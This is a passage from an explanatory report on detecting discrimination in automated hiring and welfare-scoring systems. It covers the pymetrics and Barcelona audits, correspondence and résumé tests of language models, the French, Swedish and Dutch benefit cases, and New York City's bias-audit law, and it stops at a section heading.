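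The second finding of the pymetrics study is about the roughly 534,000 people who applied to more than one position, whom the researchers could follow from one application to the next. Of those who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to exactly ten. The 10% figure is based on 35,712 people, but the 4% figure, which the paper's abstract highlights, is based on only 522, so it describes about 21 people.

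Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck, so the researchers calculated how many to expect if the decisions were independent. Suppose someone applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ. If the decisions are independent:

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four positions each reject 41.8% of applicants, which is the average in the data, and their decisions are independent, an applicant has about a 3% chance (0.418⁴) of being rejected by all four. The researchers calculated this baseline using the actual selection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaged the results. However many positions people applied to, the share rejected by all of them was higher than the baseline.

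The most obvious cause, a shared model, affected few applicants. The researchers found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, and an applicant scored twice by the same model would get the same score. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored gameplay. Pymetrics let people play only once every 330 days and reused the results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, writes that two companies using pymetrics would receive the same score for an applicant, but this is true only if the companies share a model.

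The excess could also have come from how people search for work. Those who find a job stop applying, so people with ten applications may include an unusually large share whom the models had already rejected. A simulation avoids this problem. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, regardless of which jobs each person had applied for. This was possible because the software, unlike a hiring manager, always produces the same output from the same input. The simulation produced results for 939 people and 495 models.

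No one in the sample failed with every model, and 52 models recommended even the least successful person. The researchers then made the analysis more realistic by limiting each person to the models they had actually faced and any that shared applicants with those models. Within that set, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The figure of 25 is imprecise, since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. But the risk was still higher than independent decisions would produce, so the behaviour of job seekers cannot fully explain the excess.

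A harder objection is that some applicants may have been less suited to the jobs, so employers who judged carefully and separately would often reject the same people. In reply, the researchers point to an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, the share of applicants who failed everywhere was close to the independent baseline. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Employers had little difference in quality to agree about, so their decisions would look independent even if they judged real applicants alike.

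The study therefore shows that one vendor's recommendations are correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from the vendor's methods and how much from real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because they could not measure applicants' quality. The limitation does not affect their measurement of adverse impact.

No single employer's audit could detect the pattern. Suppose two employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. About 16 people are rejected by both if the decisions are independent, but if the employers share a model, both reject the same 40. Each employer's records show 40 rejections in either case, and the impact ratios can be identical too. Only someone who can link each person's applications across employers can tell the two cases apart. The vendor can do this, as could an agency with the power to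 demand its data.

Repeated rejection is not necessarily algorithmic discrimination, because the people affected may share no protected trait. The researchers measured it for applicants as a whole, not by race. Repeated rejection could still make discrimination worse. If a timed game disadvantages someone with a hand tremor, the stored result could count against that person with every pymetrics client for 330 days.

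### Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, covering September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person may appear many times. The agency uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, within a process that has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
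3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a set of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Software does the matching in the fourth and fifth stages, and people make the other choices. The agency kept no record of the keywords that analysts chose or of their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not log when they did so, which means an analyst could have excluded all women from a search with no record of it.

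Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men. This is weak evidence of parity, because the paper does not report how many people were hired and the agency does not systematically collect information about what happens after it sends a shortlist.

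Clearer gaps appear in the shortlisting stage:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the low-paid and part-time vacancies and worse in the rest. The gap in the middle salary band is statistically significant, but the ratio of 0.786 is only just below the four-fifths threshold. Across all vacancies, analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men, more than in any of the three salary bands, so the salary figures seem to cover only part of the data. The significance tests treat each record as a separate observation, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest if the same candidates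 recur often.

Part of the gap may come from a preference against graduates of either sex. Graduates were about 40% less likely to reach a shortlist than people who had only finished secondary school, perhaps because analysts or employers avoided overqualified candidates. Women made up about 60% of candidates in several of the graduate categories, so such a preference would hurt them more. Testing this explanation would require information about skills and experience, which the records don't contain.

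The gap also narrowed over time. Men's and women's shortlisting rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and by less than 1.3 points in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which would shrink the gap in points even if women's relative chances stayed the same. But if there were roughly equal numbers of men and women, women's relative chances also improved, with the impact ratio rising from about 0.69 to 0.87. A figure that pools all five years, such as the 0.786, may not describe the agency's practice in any one of them.

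Some of the other results are hard to rely on. Galdón-Clavell reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, compared with 0.518% of Spanish candidates. Galdón-Clavell also gives the size of the non-EU group as 242, but even one candidate out of 242 would be 0.4%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or refer to a different set of records. Galdón-Clavell treats the findings on national origin as indicative only, partly because many records lacked this information.

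TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates, what weight it gives each factor or whether anyone had tested it for bias. The agency also kept no record of the candidates each search left out. The audit showed that women were less likely to reach certain shortlists, but without this information it could not determine whether the cause was the software, the analysts' choices or the employers' requirements. A woman who complained would face the same difficulty, and the agency could not find and correct a fault in the ranking.

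Galdón-Clavell also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Mozilla's *An Expanding Ecosystem*, she founded and runs Eticas.ai, a venture-backed company whose software automates the analysis and monitoring of AI systems. The audit paper recommends continuous monitoring of deployed systems with help from independent evaluation providers, a service Eticas sells. The audit was part of an EU research project on discrimination in hiring, and the EU's page on the project, CORDIS's *Dealing with discrimination in algorithmic hiring*, lists Eticas as a consortium member. These ties are a reason to have another team check the measurements and to judge the recommendation separately, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

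### What the records leave out

Operational records describe real applicants and decisions on a scale that outsiders could not reproduce, but they contain only what the organisations chose to collect. Race is the largest omission at pymetrics. Wilson and colleagues report the company's statement that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, yet most applicants in the later data have no race recorded, probably because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. If those employers' applicants or jobs differ from the rest, the true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%. The Barcelona data include no candidates over 55, and Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether they were excluded from the service or removed by a data-cleaning rule.

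Neither dataset includes job performance, so the two studies cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have performed well or whether an employer could defend its selection method as a business necessity. Bommasani and colleagues also could not determine whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative, because they did not see how it developed and chose its models.

Employers could partly fill this gap themselves. Bana advises them to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage regardless of score and see how they fare. That would test whether the scores predict anything useful and whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

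Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Of the pymetrics applicants who gave a country, only about 35% lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The researchers applied the US measure of adverse impact to every position with enough data, so their counts don't measure potential violations of US law.

The records are also old, as both datasets end in 2022 and the studies appeared in 2026. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg. Its current models may be better or worse than those in the study. Many newer hiring tools use language models to read résumés or conduct interviews, and results from games may not carry over to them.

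Access to the pymetrics data depended on the company's consent. The agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper and remove confidential information, but no power to veto the findings. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers had access until 31 December 2025. They could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end, so another team could repeat the analysis only if the vendor agreed to supply the records again. Bana says that, to the researchers' knowledge, no other independent team has had comparable access. The researchers fear their results will make vendors less willing to share data. They recommend that legislators consider requiring such access, as the EU has done for researchers who study very large online platforms.

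## How do outsiders document discrimination they cannot see from inside?

Few vendors open their records to researchers as pymetrics did, so outsiders usually have to produce or extract the evidence themselves. Some send test cases through a hiring process or a language model. Others use freedom-of-information law to get a system's code or data, or push a parliament or regulator to investigate.

### Matched applications

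In a matched test, also called a correspondence experiment, an investigator sends an employer pairs of fictitious applications that are equivalent in everything relevant to the job but differ in a signal of a protected trait, usually the name. Because the investigator assigns the names at random, a consistent gap in the replies shows that the names caused it. Operational records can't show this because real applicants differ in many ways.

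*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), a study of 108 companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, is the model for this kind of work. The researchers sampled entry-level vacancies in up to 125 counties for each company and sent each vacancy up to eight applications. They sent these in pairs, a day or two apart to avoid detection, with a distinctively Black name on one application and a distinctively white name on the other. A name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who have it belong to one race. The researchers then recorded whether the company tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

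Researchers sent companies 83,643 job applications. The companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. The impact ratio is 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but with so many applications the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 7). Unlike most audit results, this is evidence of disparate treatment, because employers are responding to the race they infer from a name.

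No applicant could have noticed that companies contacted Black applicants less often, because about three-quarters of the white-named applicants heard nothing either. Repeated tests of the same company can reveal the gap. Kline and colleagues limited the expected share of false alarms to 5% and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. These companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

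The experiment reveals less about algorithms than its size suggests. The gaps varied little between the outside software platforms that run companies' hiring websites, so the researchers doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies. Where an employer required a personality test or similar assessment, the researchers made sure that every fictitious applicant passed, so the study could not detect discrimination by those assessments. It also did not cover anything that happened after the first contact. Changing applicants' names would reveal nothing about pymetrics, whose models never received names.

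### Résumés that differ only in the name

Language models are much easier to test than employers, because a researcher can give a model the same résumé thousands of times under different names without sending employers any fake applications.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe one such experiment in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and added 80 names to the résumés, 20 each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Three openly available models converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers measured how close each résumé was to each job description. They treated the closest 10% as selected, then checked whether any group was over-represented. They did this for each model and occupation, which made 27 tests.

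Men's names came out ahead in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. White names came out ahead in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 27, so the race results must be based on a different count. When Black men's names were compared with white men's, the white men's names came out ahead every time.

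These figures are easy to misread because they are shares of tests, not of applicants. The article says that Black men's names were selected "0% of the time" against white men's, meaning they led in none of the tests. In every test, some résumés with Black men's names may still have been selected. The figures also don't show how large the gap was in each test.

Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to mirror the US population, so the models may have responded partly to how familiar a name was. A Black applicant would lose out either way, but a developer trying to fix the problem would need to know whether it came from race or familiarity. Newer studies use larger pools of names, such as the 320 first names in *Bias in the Tails* (2026), with 40 for each of eight groups.

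### Later models, opposite results

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, reran the design of the 108-company study with language models in the employer's place. Each of 14 models received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name, one profile at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443:

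gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This is almost exactly the gap found among the 108 employers. But of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many models. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

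Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it and included only one model from before 2024.

A model that seems neutral in a simple test may also show bias when the task becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple hiring prompts that warned against bias, and found almost no gap between groups. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' explanations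 for their answers sounded neutral.

Removing names did not solve the problem. Gaps also appeared when anonymous résumés mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. A college also signals prestige, so Karvonen and Marks looked for the cause inside the models. Using separate examples, they found the direction in a model's internal activations that distinguished Black from white candidates:

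u = the normalised difference between the two groups' average activations

b = the midpoint between the two groups along u

They then shifted each input's activations along u to b, so that the model could no longer use that distinction. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. This is stronger evidence that race mattered than a name swap alone, but outsiders can run this test only on a model whose internals they can edit.

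The most recent study found the opposite pattern for sex. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. It prompted each model to act as an ordinary recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

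Those versions differed in wording as well as name. The male ones used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the two kinds of cue separately. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of eight combinations of model and role, while the male-coded wording raised it in all eight. An employer that only deleted names would leave much of this gap in place.

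These studies' results may differ because of the decision tested as much as the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 recommended women for interviews more often than men in the test by Gao and colleagues, yet the DeepSeek model used by Keita and colleagues estimated higher pay for men. The two models may be different versions, but one model could also favour women for interviews and men for pay. The résumé matters too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares named résumés with nameless copies. When either a male or a female name appeared, one Gemini model marked an underqualified candidate down, while a Claude model marked a well-qualified candidate up.

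The experiments show that identity cues can change a language model's output, but the findings don't support a general claim about who benefits. A lawyer who cited the 2025 embedding results as evidence about a 2026 screening product would have a weak argument.

### From the laboratory to a deployed product

Outsiders rarely get access to commercial hiring tools, so Wilson and Caliskan use open models as an approximation. In a commercial product, the vendor writes the prompt, may remove names, and may combine the model's score with other information. The vendor can also replace the model without telling anyone. The employer's threshold and its recruiters affect the outcome too. A laboratory result is therefore a good reason to investigate a product, but it does not measure the product itself.

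Investigators could run a correspondence study, sending matched applications to an employer that uses the product. This would test the real hiring process, but if applicants with Black-sounding names did worse, outsiders would not know whether the software or a recruiter had rejected them. Bommasani and colleagues note this limit, and add that tests of a model before release cannot show its results in use. Investigators need internal records to separate the software's effect from the staff's. Private vendors can usually refuse to release these records, but public bodies often have legal duties to disclose.

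### France: reading the code of a welfare score

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households to choose which ones to check for errors and fraud. Each month the system processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. Two collectives, Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, alerted the group to the system in 2022, as the group recounts in *CAF*.

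CNAF had published some documents about the system, but they contained little or nothing about the variables and their weights. La Quadrature du Net (2022) therefore formally requested the details of the algorithm. Xenidis reports that it received only the source code of former models, with the lists of variables redacted. In November 2023 the group published the code with the variables, their weights and a set of typical claimant profiles in *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*.

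The arithmetic is simple. A text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, explains that the system gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds the coefficients, and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. The usual formula for such a conversion is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the total

If CNAF uses that formula, a characteristic worth +0.89 would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.51. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum-income or disability benefit all raise it.

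Source code is unusually strong evidence about how a score works. Anyone who has it can change one fact about an invented claimant, run the calculation again and see exactly how much that fact changes the score. But outsiders need data on real claimants to learn how many disabled people or single mothers the agency checked, and how often it found nothing wrong. The code also cannot show whether using a variable is justified, since CNAF can reply that people whose income often changes make more mistakes in their declarations.

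Fifteen organisations took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Their application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges the agency's refusal to abandon the score. Twenty-five organisations had joined by January 2026. By then, France's human-rights ombudsman had sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirms that the score discriminates. The campaigners had also obtained a 2025 internal CNAF study that they say acknowledges discriminatory effects. The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026.

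CNAF published the code of a new model on 15 January 2026. It describes the model as a tool for correcting mistakes, limiting overpayments and finding people who are owed money, and says it took an ethical approach from the design stage. Its technical presentation, CNAF (2026), credits the scoring model with 26% of detected frauds. That figure alone can't show whether the targeting is fair or even efficient, because we would also need to know how many checks the model triggered and how many of them found nothing.

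In a February court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out that even after the new release, the agency had not disclosed the 2018 model, which it used until January 2026. Outsiders can therefore read the code for the earlier and later models, but not for the disputed one, which scored claimants for more than seven years. The internal study covers both old and new models and may be the best available substitute.

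### Sweden: testing outcomes instead of code

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays temporary parental benefit to people who stay home with a sick child, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its investigators should check. The agency refused to explain how the model worked, arguing that an explanation would help people cheat. But it had earlier given data to a government inspectorate that was reviewing the system, and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained those data through a freedom-of-information request.

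The records covered more than 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had flagged most of them, but the agency had picked some at random, which made it possible to test the model for bias. If women are 70% of the people a model flags, the model could be biased, or women could be making 70% of the errors. A random sample in which women account for only half of the errors would rule out the second explanation.

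The reporters published their results in November 2024. The model had disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree, and had wrongly flagged members of these groups more often. The data were seven years old when the results came out and, unlike the French code, could not show which inputs were responsible.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

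In the Netherlands, several kinds of investigation uncovered the full story, but only after years of harm. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and reclaims it if the parents did not qualify. For years it applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld this rule until October 2019.

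Pressure to find fraud grew in 2013, after the press revealed that a gang had claimed Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians. The tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checks. Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud.

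The algorithm was only part of the cause. In the case that first drew attention, officials at the tax authority suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and decided to stop payments to hundreds of its clients, many of them from migrant families. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought the decision in court and took it to the national ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the authority had treated the families unfairly.

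Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then pursued the story using leaked documents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding records from the government. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019.

The Dutch data protection authority had the legal power to examine the systems, and in July 2020 it reported that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers and officials, parliament for passing such a harsh law, and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned in January 2021.

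The political consequences were limited, since Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. The state promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent and cancelled many debts, but tens of thousands of people came forward and many waited years for a full settlement. Some had lost their homes or marriages in the meantime. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Xenidis cites the case to show how hard it was for wrongly accused parents to learn why the system had marked them as fraudsters, let alone contest it.

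### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they require and what they can establish:

| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | Legal risk to the investigator | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | A public application form | A cue changed the employer's response, though not whether software or staff caused it | Unsettled | First stage of hiring, mostly in entry-level jobs |
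| Résumé tests on a language model | An account, or a downloadable model | A cue changed that model's output under that prompt | Low | Any model open to the public, but not the products built on it |
| Source code | A disclosure law or a leak | What each input adds to a score | Low for a request, high for an employee who leaks | Mainly public bodies, often old versions |
| Data on outcomes | Individual records, ideally with a random sample | Which groups the system flags, and how often wrongly | Low for a request, if the data are anonymous | One programme over one period |
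| Official inquiry | Legal powers, or enough political pressure to start one | Who made which decisions and what they knew | Low for officials, high for internal whistleblowers | Broad, but usually after serious harm |

Kline and colleagues say that US law has not settled whether an organisation that sends fictitious applicants in a matched test can itself sue over the result. They add that it is unclear whether statistics from such tests would win a case on their own, though they could help an agency decide whom to investigate.

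Testers also take a risk, because fake profiles usually breach a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination, a federal district court held that such a breach is not in itself a crime under the main US computer-misuse statute. A site could still close the testers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

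Investigators usually learn more by combining methods than by perfecting a single test. Someone with the French code and data like Sweden's could calculate which inputs produce a gap and how many people it affects.

### Harm that nobody reports

Each of these investigations began because someone suspected a particular system. Complaint records and incident databases can suggest other systems to investigate, but they too depend on someone having suspected a system already. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, includes the French score and lists disabled claimants and single mothers among those allegedly harmed. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases automatically from news sources, so it is unlikely to include a system that no journalist has written about. A single entry may also cover one rejected applicant or millions of scored households.

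Complaints undercount harm because people must learn that software was involved, suspect discrimination and then decide to complain. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people. If 5% of them learn that software was involved, a tenth of those suspect discrimination and a tenth of those complain, the regulator receives five complaints. If a second tool wrongly rejected the same number but its use was disclosed to all of them, the same rates would produce 100 complaints. An agency that ranked the tools by complaints would investigate the disclosed one first.

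Xenidis similarly notes that outsiders don't know where to direct their questions if a public body doesn't report that it uses a system. Finland requires its administrations to publish information about automated decision-making on their websites and to tell people when they use it in a decision. Most countries have no complete register, so a lack of complaints about a system may mean only that the people affected have never heard of it.

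## Do mandatory bias audits work?

Legislators can require companies to test their systems for discrimination and publish the results, rather than wait for complaints or leaks. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. No city or country had required bias audits of commercial software before. Researchers have since studied how many employers comply, what auditors experience and what the published audits contain, and state officials have reviewed the city's enforcement.

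### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

In an internal audit, a company's own staff test its models, as pymetrics did before releasing each one. In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, which usually sees only the data the company supplies. An independent audit comes from people the company does not pay, such as a regulator, a university team or the journalists who examined COMPAS.

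Internal auditors know the system best and can get faults fixed before they hurt anyone, but outsiders have to take their results on trust. Independent auditors are freer to publish unfavorable findings but often lack data. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) cites research from other fields in which independent audits tended to be of higher quality than internal or commissioned ones.

Local Law 144 requires an "independent auditor". But the employer or the vendor chooses and pays that auditor, so these are really commissioned audits.

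### What Local Law 144 requires

**Coverage.** The law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's later rules narrowed "substantially" to three situations, listed in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026): the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

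The job must also be linked to an office in the city, and the person must have applied for a specific position. Under the city's guidance (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), the law doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, so it probably wouldn't cover a search platform like the one in Barcelona.

The employer or employment agency must make sure that the tool has been audited within the past year. The vendor has no such duty, though it can commission one audit for all its customers. Groves and colleagues explain that the city has power over local employers but little over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or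 keep a list of them.

**Calculation.** If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then uses these rates to work out impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The figures should come from real use of the tool, but an auditor who finds too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data. The department does not define "statistically significant" or "test data" in detail. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, and they may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

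Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool. Nobody has to send the audit to the city.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use such a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

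**Penalties.** The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so a large employer could in principle owe much more.

The law does not require any particular audit result. An employer whose tool recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants complies once it posts that ratio and notifies candidates. It may still be breaking discrimination law, which a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces. Supporters of the audit law expected publicity to reduce bias because applicants would avoid biased tools, and employers and vendors would improve them to protect their reputations.

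### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have posted nothing because:

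- it uses no such tool;
- it has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool is not covered;
- it is still looking for an auditor;
- it has an audit and has chosen to withhold it;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
- it posted the documents somewhere the investigators could not find.

Some of the missing postings are breaches and some are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If a tenth did, 18 postings would mean that almost half of them complied, but if four-fifths did, only about 6% complied.

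A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every audit they could find, and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of it does. An audit is valid for only one year, but just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

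The main reason seems to be that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and references 30% each. The law covers the tool because its score outweighs every other criterion. A second employer uses the same tool but gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. It needs no audit, even though the software scores both sets of applicants the same way. Few employers write down such weights, and the law offers applicants no procedure for challenging what an employer says the weights are.

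Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023 and concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt. The interviewees knew the market closely, but their accounts are not a count of companies. Groves and colleagues also blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. Some of them belonged to civil society groups that had sent the city comments on the draft rules, so they were not neutral on this question. Their account fits the small number of postings, though the definition would lead to few postings regardless of who had lobbied for it.

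### What a published audit can conceal

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. In a larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results are compatible because reports contain about 30 ratios on average, so a 4% share is roughly one low ratio per report. Many low ratios will concern small groups and may be due to chance. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

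Neither figure says much about the tools, because so much information is missing. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the gaps could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and a further x applicants are of unknown group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

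s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 220 of 400 white applicants (55%) and 100 of 200 Black applicants (50%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.91. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the ratio anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21.

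By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the missing applicants will not all belong to one group. If they are spread across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. Even 28% is too many for anyone to treat a published ratio as proof that a tool is free of bias.

Pooling data can also hide a disparity at a single employer. An employer may rely on an audit that combines data from many users of the same tool if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Under the department's guidance, the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of job. Suppose 50,000 Black and 50,000 white applicants are assessed and half of each group passes, except that one employer rejects all 500 of its Black applicants. The pooled ratio is 0.99,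 and that employer can comply by posting it. Pooling concealed real gaps in the pymetrics records in the same way.

Readers of an audit often cannot tell whose data it uses. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted about tools from the vendor HireVue, and think the reports probably share the same analysis. The law allows companies to share an analysis, but a rejected applicant who opens Pfizer's audit will naturally assume that it describes Pfizer's hiring.

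The measure for scoring tools can also miss discrimination, because it compares the shares of each group that score above the median, and few employers use the median as their cutoff. If the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with averages of 50 and 48 and a standard deviation of 10, the ratio of those shares is 0.85. For an employer that interviews only people who score above 65, the ratio is 0.67.

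Test data, which appeared in 16% of the reports, can be worse than no data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Such an audit shows nothing about how the tool affects real people.

Auditors also applied the required formula inconsistently. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group. Most of these cases occurred because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

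Finally, an audit has to cover only race and sex, not age, disability, pregnancy or religion, and nearly every auditor kept to that minimum. The 2% rule also often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants from the results.

### Why bad results seldom appear

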